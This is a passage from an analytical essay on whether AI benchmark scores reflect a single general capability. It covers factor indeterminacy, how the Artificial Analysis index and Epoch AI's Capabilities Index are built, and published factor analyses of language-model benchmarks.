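Zhu's twelve benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.79, which puts them close to the second row of the table. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks, in which one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. If every squared loading were 0.75, S would be 30, ρ² would be 0.97 and the lowest correlation between admissible factors would be 0.94. The real loadings are unequal, which makes S larger for the same average squared loading. So if the one-factor model is true of batteries like these, Wilson's objection has little force against them.

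The formula for ρ² can't be used to check that condition, because it assumes the one-factor model. The battery of two maths and two coding benchmarks in the previous section needed two factors, but fitting a single factor with equal loadings of 0.73 still gives ρ² = 0.82. The battery whose six correlations were all 0.53 gives the same value, and one factor fitted that battery perfectly. Near-duplicate benchmarks are also a problem, because S counts every benchmark as independent evidence about the factor. Adding a second version of the same coding test would raise S without adding much information about the models.

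A high ρ² also does not show what the factor represents. A battery might determine every model's factor value almost exactly, yet those values might track only model size. For most AI batteries, whether a single factor accounts for the scores and what it represents matter much more than the indeterminacy of its values.

### Guttman's images and the universe of tasks

Two years before his paper on determinacy, Guttman defined what tests have in common without referring to an unobserved variable. *Image Theory for the Structure of Quantitative Variates* (Guttman, 1953) starts from a universe of infinitely many tests, from which a researcher has picked a few. Linear regression predicts each test in this battery from all the others. Guttman calls the prediction the test's partial image and the error its partial anti-image. As the battery grows to include the whole universe, the partial image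 approaches a limit, the total image. The "common part" of a test is this total image, which is predicted from other observable scores.

In the battery of four benchmarks with loadings of 0.5, the partial image of each benchmark accounts for 12.5% of its variance, half of the 25% that is common variance under the factor model. In the battery of twelve, the partial image accounts for 77%, and the communality is 79%. If the one-factor model holds, the image's share equals the communality multiplied by the ρ² of the remaining benchmarks. The shortfall therefore comes from indeterminacy, and it disappears as more benchmarks with similar loadings are added. Guttman showed that image theory also applies to patterns of correlation that common factors can't describe.

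It does need a specified universe of tests. For example, a coding benchmark might correlate at 0.8 with other coding benchmarks and at 0.4 with maths benchmarks, which correlate at 0.8 with one another. If all the other tests in the universe are maths benchmarks, the coding benchmark's total image has 20% of the benchmark's variance. If the universe has an unlimited supply of both kinds, the figure is 80%. The benchmark and the models are the same in both cases, so how much of the benchmark is "common" is undefined until someone specifies the other tests.

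Anyone who claims that an index measures a general trait therefore has to define the universe of tasks that the trait covers. "General capability" might refer to answering questions with short, checkable answers or to doing all the work that people do on computers. The same battery could be a selection from either universe, and we can't tell from its correlations which one its makers had in mind.

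McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, suggests finding out what test developers think they are measuring by asking on what grounds they would add another item. Someone with a few questions about emotional stability can see that a question about coping with problems belongs with them and that a question about liking most people doesn't. McDonald thinks that psychologists almost always decide this from the meaning of the items and hardly ever from a theory of their cause. Some universes of possible items are very small. A test on the keys of Beethoven's symphonies can have only nine items. Haydn's 104 symphonies might provide enough items to treat the universe as infinite, and arithmetic offers as many items as anyone could want.

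Developers of capability indices face McDonald's question every time they replace a saturated benchmark. If they choose the new one only because current models score poorly on it, they are selecting for difficulty without deciding what belongs in the universe. The trait that the index supposedly measures can then change while the index continues without a break.

### Adding tests without limit

If the universe of tests is defined, Wilson's objection has a good reply. Spearman had already appealed to an endless supply of tests in 1929, and McDonald and the psychologist Stanley Mulaik worked out the mathematics in the 1970s. They defined a person's factor value by the scores on the whole universe. A finite battery then estimates that value with a known error, much as a poll estimates the opinion of an electorate. McDonald adds that on this view the trait is not really latent, because it is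 the limit of a sequence of observations that is possible in principle, though nobody can complete it.

The formula supports this reply if the new benchmarks' loadings stay above some fixed positive value. Each benchmark adds λ²/(1 − λ²) to S, so S then grows without limit and ρ² approaches 1. Peeters proves a similar result for several correlated factors. But if the first benchmark adds 3 to S and each later one adds half as much as the one before it, S never reaches 6 and ρ² stays below 0.86, however many benchmarks are added. McDonald conjectures that test writers commonly produce their best items first, and that later items fit the domain less clearly and start to fall into subgroups.

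Steiger considers the approach circular because it assumes that unseen tests will share the factor found in the current ones. Mulaik had suggested a series of studies, each adding new tests and checking that the old factors survived. Steiger answered that even when the check succeeds, the factor is only as determinate as the latest battery makes it. When it fails, the researcher can always say that the new tests came from the wrong domain.

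That excuse is available only if the domain has no definition independent of the factor. An AI evaluator could define the domain as all resolved bug reports in public Python projects and draw tasks from it at random. If the one-factor model failed on a new draw, the evaluator would learn something. It is much harder to say what would count as a random draw from "general capability".

A different objection is that two people could extend the same battery in different ways and arrive at different factors. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson studied what he called singly conforming tests, which each fit the one-factor model when added to a battery alone but not when added together. In one of Thomson's examples, repeated by McDonald, one test has a loading of 0.8 on the battery's factor and the other a loading of 0.4. They would correlate at 0.32 if they shared only the factor, but their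 correlation could be anything from −0.23 to 0.87 without changing how well either test fits on its own. Thomson (1951), in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, also has a section on the danger of "reifying" factors, or treating them as things.

McDonald extends the argument from single tests to two endless series of tests, each added to the same original battery. The correlation between the scores from the two series could be as low as 2ρ² − 1, the bound that Guttman had derived by adding arbitrary numbers. Two groups that both started from the four benchmarks with loadings of 0.5 might get general factors that correlate at only 0.14. If they started from the twelve strongly correlated benchmarks, the two factors would correlate at 0.96 or more.

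McDonald illustrates how extensions could diverge by imagining that questions about feeling anxious when alone are added to one anxiety test and questions about feeling anxious in a crowd to another. Extraversion would affect the two sets of answers in opposite directions. Similarly, one group might extend an AI index with reasoning tasks that reward very long deliberation, and another with tasks that have a tight time limit. But McDonald couldn't see how to construct the most extreme case on purpose, and he notes that an analysis of individual items would reveal the extra factor. An index maker who analyses only the total score on each benchmark could miss it.

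### Components instead of factors, or predictions with error bars

The psychologist Peter Schönemann, who revived the debate in the 1970s, and his co-author Steiger took a harder line. They thought that defenders of factor analysis had spent decades explaining the problem away. Steiger writes that indeterminacy disappears only in "a kind of factor analytic never-never land". In 1976 they described an alternative to factors that they called regression components, which are weighted sums of the observed scores. Principal components are the best-known example. Regression components avoid indeterminacy, but the parts of the scores they leave unexplained generally correlate with one another, so they don't explain the correlations between scores as a common factor would.

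McDonald asks critics who rely on the algebra alone to show how the alternative factor values could arise from measurements of real people. A random number generator doesn't meet that demand. Rival extensions of a test battery might meet it, so they are a more serious worry than Guttman's arbitrary numbers.

Schönemann and Steiger were right about any published index, which is a composite of scores even if its weights come from a factor model. Psychometricians call tests reflective if the trait causes the scores, and formative if the scores define the index. *Treating reflective indicators as causal-formative indicators* (2016) argues that computing factor scores means treating reflective tests as formative ones, since the result is a weighted sum of the tests. Fitting a factor model does give the index maker a principled set of weights and, if the factor exists, an estimate of how close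 the sum comes to it.

The statistician David Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that none of this was a problem. He treated the factor as a random variable and a factor score as a prediction of it, which should have an error bar like any other prediction. If the variables are normally distributed, the standard deviation of an AI model's factor value, given its scores, is 1/√(1 + S). That is 0.65 in the battery of four and 0.15 in the battery of twelve. Even in the larger battery, two models' estimates must be about 0.4 standard deviations apart for us to be 95% confident which model is higher on the factor, and the top models on a leaderboard are often closer than that.

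Peeters agrees that such error bars are important but denies that they solve the problem. The predictions lack properties that the model requires the factor to have. In the battery of four, their variance is 0.57 instead of 1, and subtracting their contribution from the scores leaves remainders that still correlate with the predictions.

This objection matters little to someone who only wants to rank AI models, and Bartholomew's error bars are the right tool for that. It matters more for the claim that the index measures a trait. If I predict people's heights from their shoe sizes, I can check each prediction with a tape measure. An estimate of a model's position on a common factor can be checked only with more tests from the same universe of tests, so its error bar has a clear meaning only if someone has defined that universe.

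## How are current capability indices computed?

The benchmark weights in a capability index can be chosen by hand or computed from the scores. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is an average with chosen weights. Epoch AI computes the ECI by fitting a latent-variable model, in which each AI model has an unobserved capability that is estimated from the scores. A principal component's weights are also computed from the scores, but this requires no hypothesis about what produced the scores.

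### An average with chosen weights

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, calls its index a "helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence". Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine benchmarks in version 5.0.1 (November 2026). They fall into four categories, each worth 25% of the index.

| Category | Benchmark | What models do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Tasks from long business projects | 15% |
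| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work on the command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall of facts (10%) and avoiding false answers (5%) | 15% |
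| | HLE-Diamond | Difficult knowledge and reasoning questions | 10% |

The index is a weighted sum of the benchmark scores. The formula has no term for an unobserved trait, so the index is formative, and no pattern of scores could be evidence against it.

Artificial Analysis chose the weights and changes them when its priorities change. In June 2026 it raised the share of agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, from 25% to 34% to emphasise them. In October it went back to four equal categories. The company said in its announcement of the September version that it was giving more weight to benchmarks with private questions to prevent developers from gaming the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). These reasons are sensible, but they concern what the company wants to reward and would apply equally if the nine benchmarks were uncorrelated.

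The stated weights don't fully determine how much each benchmark matters. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which the company turns into a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A lead of 100 Elo points is worth 5 percentage points on the benchmark and 0.75 points on the index. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would be worth 1.5 points on the index, although the table would still give AA-Briefcase a weight of 15%. How much each question counts also depends on the number of questions in the benchmark. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions and the CritPt subset has 40, but both have a weight of 10%, so one CritPt physics problem counts as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions.

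The set of benchmarks changes quickly. The October revision dropped four that had carried 35% of the weight in September. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning writer who republishes the scores, warns that a difference between scores from two versions may reflect the new tests as well as the new models.

Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular professions, which reuse most of these benchmarks. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the weights depend on how often each capability appears in a field's real-world tasks. AutomationBench-AA makes up 35% of the index for strategy and operations and 5% of the index for law. Someone choosing a model for a law firm has a good reason to prefer the legal weights, whether or not they believe in a trait of legal ability.

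A fixed-weight average requires a score for every model on every benchmark. Artificial Analysis gets these scores by running the tests itself, under the same conditions for every model. This makes the scores more consistent than ones compiled from many sources, but the average can't compare a current model with one from 2023 that was never run on the current tests.

### Weights from the scores

A principal component would replace the company's judgement with a calculation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites a 2024 study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto that reduced benchmark scores to a few components. Within certain model families, these components rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model.

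The standard calculation also needs a complete table. Epoch AI's table for the Rosetta Stone paper covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores existed. Computing a component would have required discarding most of the table or estimating the missing four-fifths. The ECI avoids this by describing each benchmark with a curve, so it can use whatever scores a model has.

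### The model behind the ECI

The ECI's formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is its slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A steep slope means scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of capability. The paper, by researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, links the slope to how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty.

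Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to compare those benchmarks. If many models score well on benchmark A and badly on benchmark B, B must be harder. A new model tested only on B and other hard benchmarks can then be placed on the same scale as an old model tested only on A and other easy ones. This requires benchmarks to have models in common, so the researchers left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

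They estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares, choosing the values that minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. They added a regularisation penalty on large parameter values, which keeps the estimates from becoming extreme when there is little data.

The scores alone don't fix the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences C_m − D_b, and therefore the predicted scores, unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The researchers fixed the scale by anchoring it to WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning benchmark, whose difficulty they set to 0 and slope to 1. That left 179 capabilities, 37 difficulties and 37 slopes, or 253 numbers to estimate from 1,324 scores.

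With these settings, a predicted score on WinoGrande takes one line to work out. The paper gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a capability of 1.60, so its predicted score is

$$\sigma\big(1\times(1.60-0)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.60}}=\frac{1}{1+0.202}=0.83$$

GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting has a capability of 2.65 and a predicted score of 93%. A capability gap of about one unit corresponds to only ten percentage points here because the test is easy and both models are near the maximum score.

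### The Bayesian version

In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, keeping the same curve. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, justifies the change by its better-founded estimates of uncertainty. The new method starts from a prior distribution, a range of plausible values for each unknown, and uses the scores to narrow it. Each AI model then gets a range of capabilities instead of a single best value. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the published ECI is the mean of this range, with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the capability if the statistical model is right.

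Epoch AI now makes the difficulties add up to zero and the slopes multiply to one, instead of using WinoGrande as an anchor. It then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, which is a stricter rule than the paper's.

In the new version, each benchmark has its own noise parameter, σ_b, which is the standard deviation of scores around the curve when the expected score is 50%. At any other expected score μ, the standard deviation is 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)), so it shrinks towards either end. The curve also flattens at the ends, where one more ECI point raises the expected score by only α_b μ(1 − μ). Dividing the noise by this gradient gives the approximate uncertainty in a model's ECI if that benchmark were the only evidence:

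$$\frac{2\sigma_b}{\alpha_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}$$

Two benchmarks from Epoch AI's documentation show the effect. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. The highest ECI in the table, 174, is the record that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*. The uncertainties are based on an assumed noise parameter of 0.1 for both benchmarks.

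| | WeirdML: expected score | WeirdML: uncertainty | ARC-AGI: expected score | ARC-AGI: uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (ECI 130) | 23% | 6.0 points | 4% | 5.0 points |
| GPT-5 (ECI 150) | 59% | 5.1 points | 72% | 2.1 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (ECI 174) | 91% | 8.6 points | 99.8% | 19 points |

When statisticians combine several estimates, they weight each by one over its squared uncertainty. For a model near GPT-5's level, ARC-AGI counts nearly six times as much as WeirdML. For a model near Fable 5.2's level, WeirdML counts about five times as much as ARC-AGI, because almost every model at that level would solve nearly all of ARC-AGI's puzzles. The ECI is therefore still a composite of each model's scores, but the weights change with the model's capability, favoring benchmarks that separate models of similar strength.

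The flat ends of the curve also make it hard to estimate the difficulty of very hard benchmarks. If every model scores close to zero, it is hard to tell from the data whether a benchmark is difficult or extremely difficult. For this reason, the researchers thought their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks were probably too high.

Perfect scores create a related problem. The Bayesian version uses a beta distribution, which can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI records a perfect score as 0.999. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) argues that the results depend on this choice. A small calculation supports the objection. If a model's only score is 100% on ARC-AGI and the noise parameter is again 0.1, the best-fitting ECI is about 166.5 when the score is recorded as 0.999 and about 168.8 when it is recorded as 0.9999.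 Scores on other benchmarks would reduce this difference, but it is comparable to the two-point gap that Epoch AI reported between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026.

### What equal steps on the scale mean

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. In the formula, a 10-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by e^(10α_b), whatever the model's starting score. This factor is 8.2 for ARC-AGI and 2.2 for WeirdML.

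The scores don't require this scale. If we define c = e^C and d = e^D, the same model becomes

$$\text{score}=\frac{c^{\alpha}}{c^{\alpha}+d^{\alpha}}$$

Every predicted score stays the same, but a steady rise in C becomes an exponential rise in c. The data determine the order of the models, and the S-shaped curve determines the spacing between them. The paper also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted about equally well. So a claim that one gap in the ECI is twice as large as another depends partly on the choice of curve, which the fit hardly tests.

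### Whole benchmarks instead of single questions

The ECI's curve comes from item response theory (IRT), which psychometricians developed to place test-takers' ability and test difficulty on one scale. In IRT's two-parameter logistic model, a person's probability of answering a question correctly is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the question separates people whose ability is near b. Ability, difficulty and discrimination correspond to the ECI's capability, difficulty and slope.

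IRT works with right and wrong answers to individual questions, but the ECI uses one average score per benchmark. For MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a single number summarizes roughly 16,000 questions. The researchers used averages because many benchmarks have no public question-level results, and they wanted a wide range of tasks and difficulties. This gave them much broader coverage than earlier applications of IRT to language models, but they could no longer check several of IRT's assumptions.

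One of these concerns the shape of the curve. Even if every question followed an S-shaped curve, their average might not. Suppose half the questions in a benchmark are very easy and half are very hard. As models improve, their scores will rise to 50%, stay there for a long stretch and then rise again. No single S-shaped curve can reproduce this pattern.

The more serious loss is that the results depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. According to the paper, splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty in effect doubles its weight in the fit. Suppose a model has taken one maths and one coding benchmark with the same slope and noise. Its maths score alone implies an ECI of 150 and its coding score alone implies 160, so its combined ECI is about 155. Entering the coding benchmark as two halves raises the combined ECI to about 157 and reduces the uncertainty by almost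 a fifth, although the model has answered no new questions.

The two halves break local independence, but the formula treats them as independent evidence. Any new benchmark that resembles an existing one also pulls the ECI towards the skills they share. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, which may limit the duplication but still leaves the battery's balance to judgement. So although the ECI's weights come from a statistical fit, its makers' choices affect them almost as much as they do in the Artificial Analysis index.

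### How well one number fits

R² is the share of the variance in a benchmark's scores that the predictions account for. In the paper, it averaged 0.71 across benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 across those with more than 40. The typical error was about ten percentage points. These results are good for predictions based on one number per model, and they support the claim that the ECI summarises its table. However, the researchers predicted scores they had already used in the fit, so the results are weaker evidence about new benchmarks. Epoch AI also found correlations between the ECI and its component benchmarks ranging from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90, and the same caution applies to them.

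The formula's errors are systematic. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software projects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can identify where a picture was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers took this as weak evidence that Anthropic had optimised more for code and Google for images.

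More recent results point the same way for code. Epoch AI now calculates separate indices from its mathematics and software benchmarks, on the same scale as the general ECI. Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a page listing work by the head of its capabilities-tracking team, includes a comparison from September 2026:

| | General ECI | Software ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

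Astra led Fable 5.1 on the general index but trailed it on software. Astra's mathematics index of 170 was a record, so its general score averaged a clear strength in mathematics with a relative weakness in software. These differences are small compared with the 36-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Astra, which is why one number can describe about two years of progress well and still mislead someone choosing between two current models.

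The paper's central assumption is that one number can capture a model's capabilities, which it acknowledges is "of course not the case". Its main reason for using a single number is simplicity. The researchers wanted to know whether the simplest version would produce useful results, and they proposed a version with several dimensions as future work.

### Four axes and human test-takers

In August 2026 other researchers built such a version to put people on the ECI's scale, which a single axis couldn't do. Most people score almost perfectly on puzzles like ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse. A single axis applies the same ranking of benchmark difficulty to both groups, so it will be wrong about one of them.

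The researchers began by refitting the single-axis model with nine human groups, ranging from average people to committees of experts. They set the scale using Epoch AI's two reference values, 130 and 150, but the values for other models still differed from the official ones for three reasons. First, the researchers started with a larger set of benchmarks and removed eight that people find easy. Second, they treated each reasoning setting of a model as a separate entry, whereas Epoch AI takes a model's best score on each benchmark and publishes one value. Claude Fable 5 therefore had one official ECI but four values in the refit. Third, the human scores affected the estimated difficulty of every benchmark that people took.

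In the four-axis version, each test-taker has four abilities, and each benchmark has a positive loading on all of them. The loadings weight the abilities, and the weighted sum replaces the single capability in the S-shaped curve. The curve also starts at the score that random guessing would earn, such as 25% on a test with four options. The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that loaded most purely on them:

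| Axis | Typical benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and visual physics puzzles |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science questions, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index |
| Legacy question-answering | Older, mostly saturated tests |

The data didn't determine these axes. Only 6% of the table had scores, an average of about six per test-taker, and repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. This is Thurstone's problem of where to draw the axes, made worse by missing data. The researchers then assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every axis, but the runs still disagreed. The runs agreed on one set of axes only after the researchers also assumed that each new release in a family of AI models is likely to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups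 much lower on the agentic axis than the other six.

Four axes predicted held-out scores far better than one did, but the comparison included the human groups and the puzzles they find easy, so a single axis was bound to do badly. The result shows that people and AI models don't fit on one axis together, but it doesn't show how many axes AI models need by themselves. The original ECI used no information about dates, so an upward trend in its values came from the scores. In the four-axis version, part of any trend may come from the assumption about new releases. This is clearest on the legacy axis. No leading model has taken the tests that define that axis most purely, so the leading models' positions on it come mainly from the prior.

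### A capability in the formula

Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test and says that it is meant to capture "a broad, underlying capability". The formula represents this capability as C. Epoch AI included C in the formula before looking at any scores, and the fitting procedure will produce a value of C for every eligible model whether or not the models have such a trait.

Suppose four benchmarks, two in maths and two in coding, all have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. One model scores 80% on both maths benchmarks and 20% on both coding benchmarks, and another scores 20% on maths and 80% on coding. The best-fitting capability for both models is 0, which gives a predicted score of 50% on every benchmark. Both models therefore get the same index value, although all eight predictions are wrong by 30 percentage points.

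The Bayesian version would treat these errors as random scatter by raising the noise parameters. Its error bars reflect uncertainty about a model's position on the assumed axis, but not the possibility of a second axis. A second axis would produce errors that correlate across benchmarks, like those of the Claude models on coding tests.

The current formula also assumes part of the positive manifold. Its prior allows only positive slopes, so the expected score on every benchmark must rise with capability. If more capable models tended to do worse on some benchmark, the best possible fit would be a nearly flat curve with a lot of noise. Evidence for a general trait therefore has to come from the correlations between the scores and the pattern of the errors, which a table of estimated capabilities doesn't include.

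## Do AI benchmark scores fit a single common factor?

Since 2023, several groups have run factor analyses on AI benchmark scores. One found a single factor and another found eight. In the largest study, a general factor plus six narrower ones fitted the data better than a single factor, but still not well. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different AI models, benchmarks and rules for counting factors.

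### Rules for counting factors

Chance errors keep the eigenvalues of real data above zero, so researchers need a rule for how many components to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, on the grounds that a component should capture more variance than a single standardised benchmark. Parallel analysis compares the real eigenvalues with those from random data. The researcher generates many tables of unrelated scores, each with as many models and benchmarks as the real one, and averages their largest eigenvalues, their second-largest, and so on. A component is kept only if its eigenvalue is larger than the random average of the same rank.

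The comparison with chance matters most when there are few models. If 60 models had unrelated scores on 44 benchmarks, about 18 of the 44 eigenvalues would still exceed 1, so Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, would keep about 18 factors that reflect only noise. The largest eigenvalue would be above 3.

Both rules can also miss a real factor. Suppose that five maths and five coding benchmarks correlate at 0.85 within each subject and 0.70 across subjects. The eigenvalues are 7.9, 0.9 and eight of 0.15, so Kaiser's rule keeps one component. With 156 models, the second eigenvalue of random data averages about 1.3, so parallel analysis in its usual form also keeps one. The eigenvalues must add up to 10, so the first component leaves only 2.1 for the other nine. A second component would need almost half of that to pass Kaiser's rule and more than half to pass parallel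 analysis. Yet a single factor doesn't fit these correlations, because it would make two tetrad products equal, and they are 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72 and 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. Parallel analysis is more sensitive to such factors when it is run on the correlation table with communalities on the diagonal.

### Testing whether the factors fit

Exploratory factor analysis lets every benchmark load on every factor. The researcher picks the number of factors, rotates the axes, and names the factors after seeing the loadings. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher states beforehand which benchmarks load on which factors and fixes the other loadings at zero. Hardy and colleagues prefer confirmatory analysis because it turns a theory of what the benchmarks measure into constraints that the data can contradict.

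Either kind of analysis predicts a table of correlations, and fit indices measure how far the prediction is from the data. The statistic χ² measures the gap, and it grows with the number of AI models, n. The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of restrictions that the factors place on the correlations, such as the two restrictions in a one-factor model of four benchmarks. Two common indices are the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) and the comparative fit index (CFI):

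$$\text{RMSEA}=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2-df}{df\,(n-1)}} \qquad\qquad \text{CFI}=1-\frac{\chi^2-df}{\chi^2_0-df_0}$$

The subscript 0 marks a null model in which no benchmarks correlate, and any negative difference counts as zero. RMSEA measures the misfit per restriction, and CFI is the share of the null model's misfit that the factors remove. By the traditional standards, a model fits well if its RMSEA is at most 0.06 and its CFI is at least 0.95. Hardy and colleagues warn that these cut-offs come from simulations with 200 to 500 respondents and fewer than 30 variables.

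Fit indices can distinguish batteries whose first principal components explain the same share of the variance. In two of the earlier examples, each with four benchmarks, that share was 65%. A single factor fits the battery whose six correlations were all 0.53 exactly, with an RMSEA of 0 and a CFI of 1. In the battery of two maths and two coding benchmarks, even the best single factor fits poorly, with an RMSEA of about 0.63 and a CFI of about 0.65. A single factor also fits the battery of ten poorly, with an RMSEA of 0.25 and a CFI of 0.83, although both counting rules gave a count of one.

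### The first studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a Stanford University test suite. The correlations between tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56. The researchers chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which weighs better fit against extra complexity. This gave three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The three factors together accounted for 82% of the variance, and the researchers concluded that language models' capabilities are "not monolithic".

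Their three-factor model fitted badly, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26. They attributed the poor fit to the small sample and repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with few cases. They again found three factors, with nearly the same grouping of tasks. This agreement makes the grouping more credible, but the original model still fits badly.

The grouping also depends on very few models. The two most capable models, both versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the reasoning factor, and no other model scored above 1.04. Those two account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores, so the factor mostly separates them from the other 27. Most of the main tasks on the language-modelling factor measure how well a model predicts the next piece of text, so that factor may partly reflect a shared method of testing, a problem Campbell and Fiske warned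 about.

Burnell and colleagues could have reported the same data as evidence of general capability. If 27 tasks correlate at 0.56 on average, an equally weighted sum of them accounts for (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27 = 58% of the total variance, and the first principal component must account for at least as much. That is more than the share Epoch AI later reported as evidence of a dominant general dimension. Burnell and colleagues reported three factors because they rotated the axes towards separate groups of tasks, which divides up the variance that a first component would capture. These factors correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could underlie them.

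Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with far more models, downloading scores for 3,862 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were slight variants of one another, so Ilić and Gignac used clustering to remove near-duplicates, then dropped models with similar names and the same number of parameters. This left 591 models, and the results were similar in larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415.

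One study used twelve tests to represent four abilities from research on human intelligence: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular fields. AI models' scores on the tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human cognitive tests. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. The analysis found only one narrower factor, which combined field knowledge with reading and writing. Kearns describes the fit of this factor model as acceptable.

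Ilić and Gignac called the general factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only learned achievement. Their results support a general factor, but not as the only common factor, because scores on the knowledge and reading tests were related in a way that the general factor didn't explain. The four categories of human ability also didn't appear as four separate factors, so a test may not measure the same ability in a language model as in a person.

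### One factor or eight?

The strongest recent result for a single factor comes from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. The paper analyzed 156 models using ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, each with more than 100 scores. Parallel analysis indicated a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.

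These numbers show that the ten benchmarks share much of their variance. They are weaker evidence that the benchmarks share only one factor, because the battery of five maths and five coding benchmarks would produce similar numbers. One factor with equal loadings would account for about 77% of the variance in that battery, and the usual form of parallel analysis would keep only that factor. To rule out a second factor, the researchers would need to show that the first one reproduces the correlations between individual benchmarks.

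The researchers took the result as a sign that current benchmarks are redundant, and they proposed three tests adapted from neuropsychology. One uses Raven's matrices, grids of patterns with a missing piece that the test-taker has to pick. Scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the average score on standard benchmarks. Only ten models were tested, so the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. If it is near zero, the single factor depends on leaving such tasks out of the set of benchmarks.

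Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, ran 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, which they labelled as skills, including general language understanding, long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. They chose the number of factors by Kaiser's rule and by requiring the factors to explain 85% of the variance. Kaiser's rule sets a very low bar for keeping a factor in a table of this size, and the 85% requirement adds minor factors whenever the major ones explain less than that.

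The eight factors are at least stable. When the researchers removed 30% of the models at random, the factors rotated by less than 14 degrees on average, and removing any single task changed them even less. With only six or seven factors, some skills merged or disappeared. But some of the factors are narrow. The one for social and ethical judgement, for example, has no loading above 0.38, so it explains at most 14% of the variance in any one task.

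The analysis also assumed that the eight skills are uncorrelated. If a general factor affects all the tasks, rotating the factors while keeping them uncorrelated spreads it across several of them, so it does not appear as a separate factor. The eight-skill result is therefore compatible with a strong general factor. The researchers could have looked for one by letting the skills correlate and then analysing those correlations, as the Thurstones did with their six abilities.

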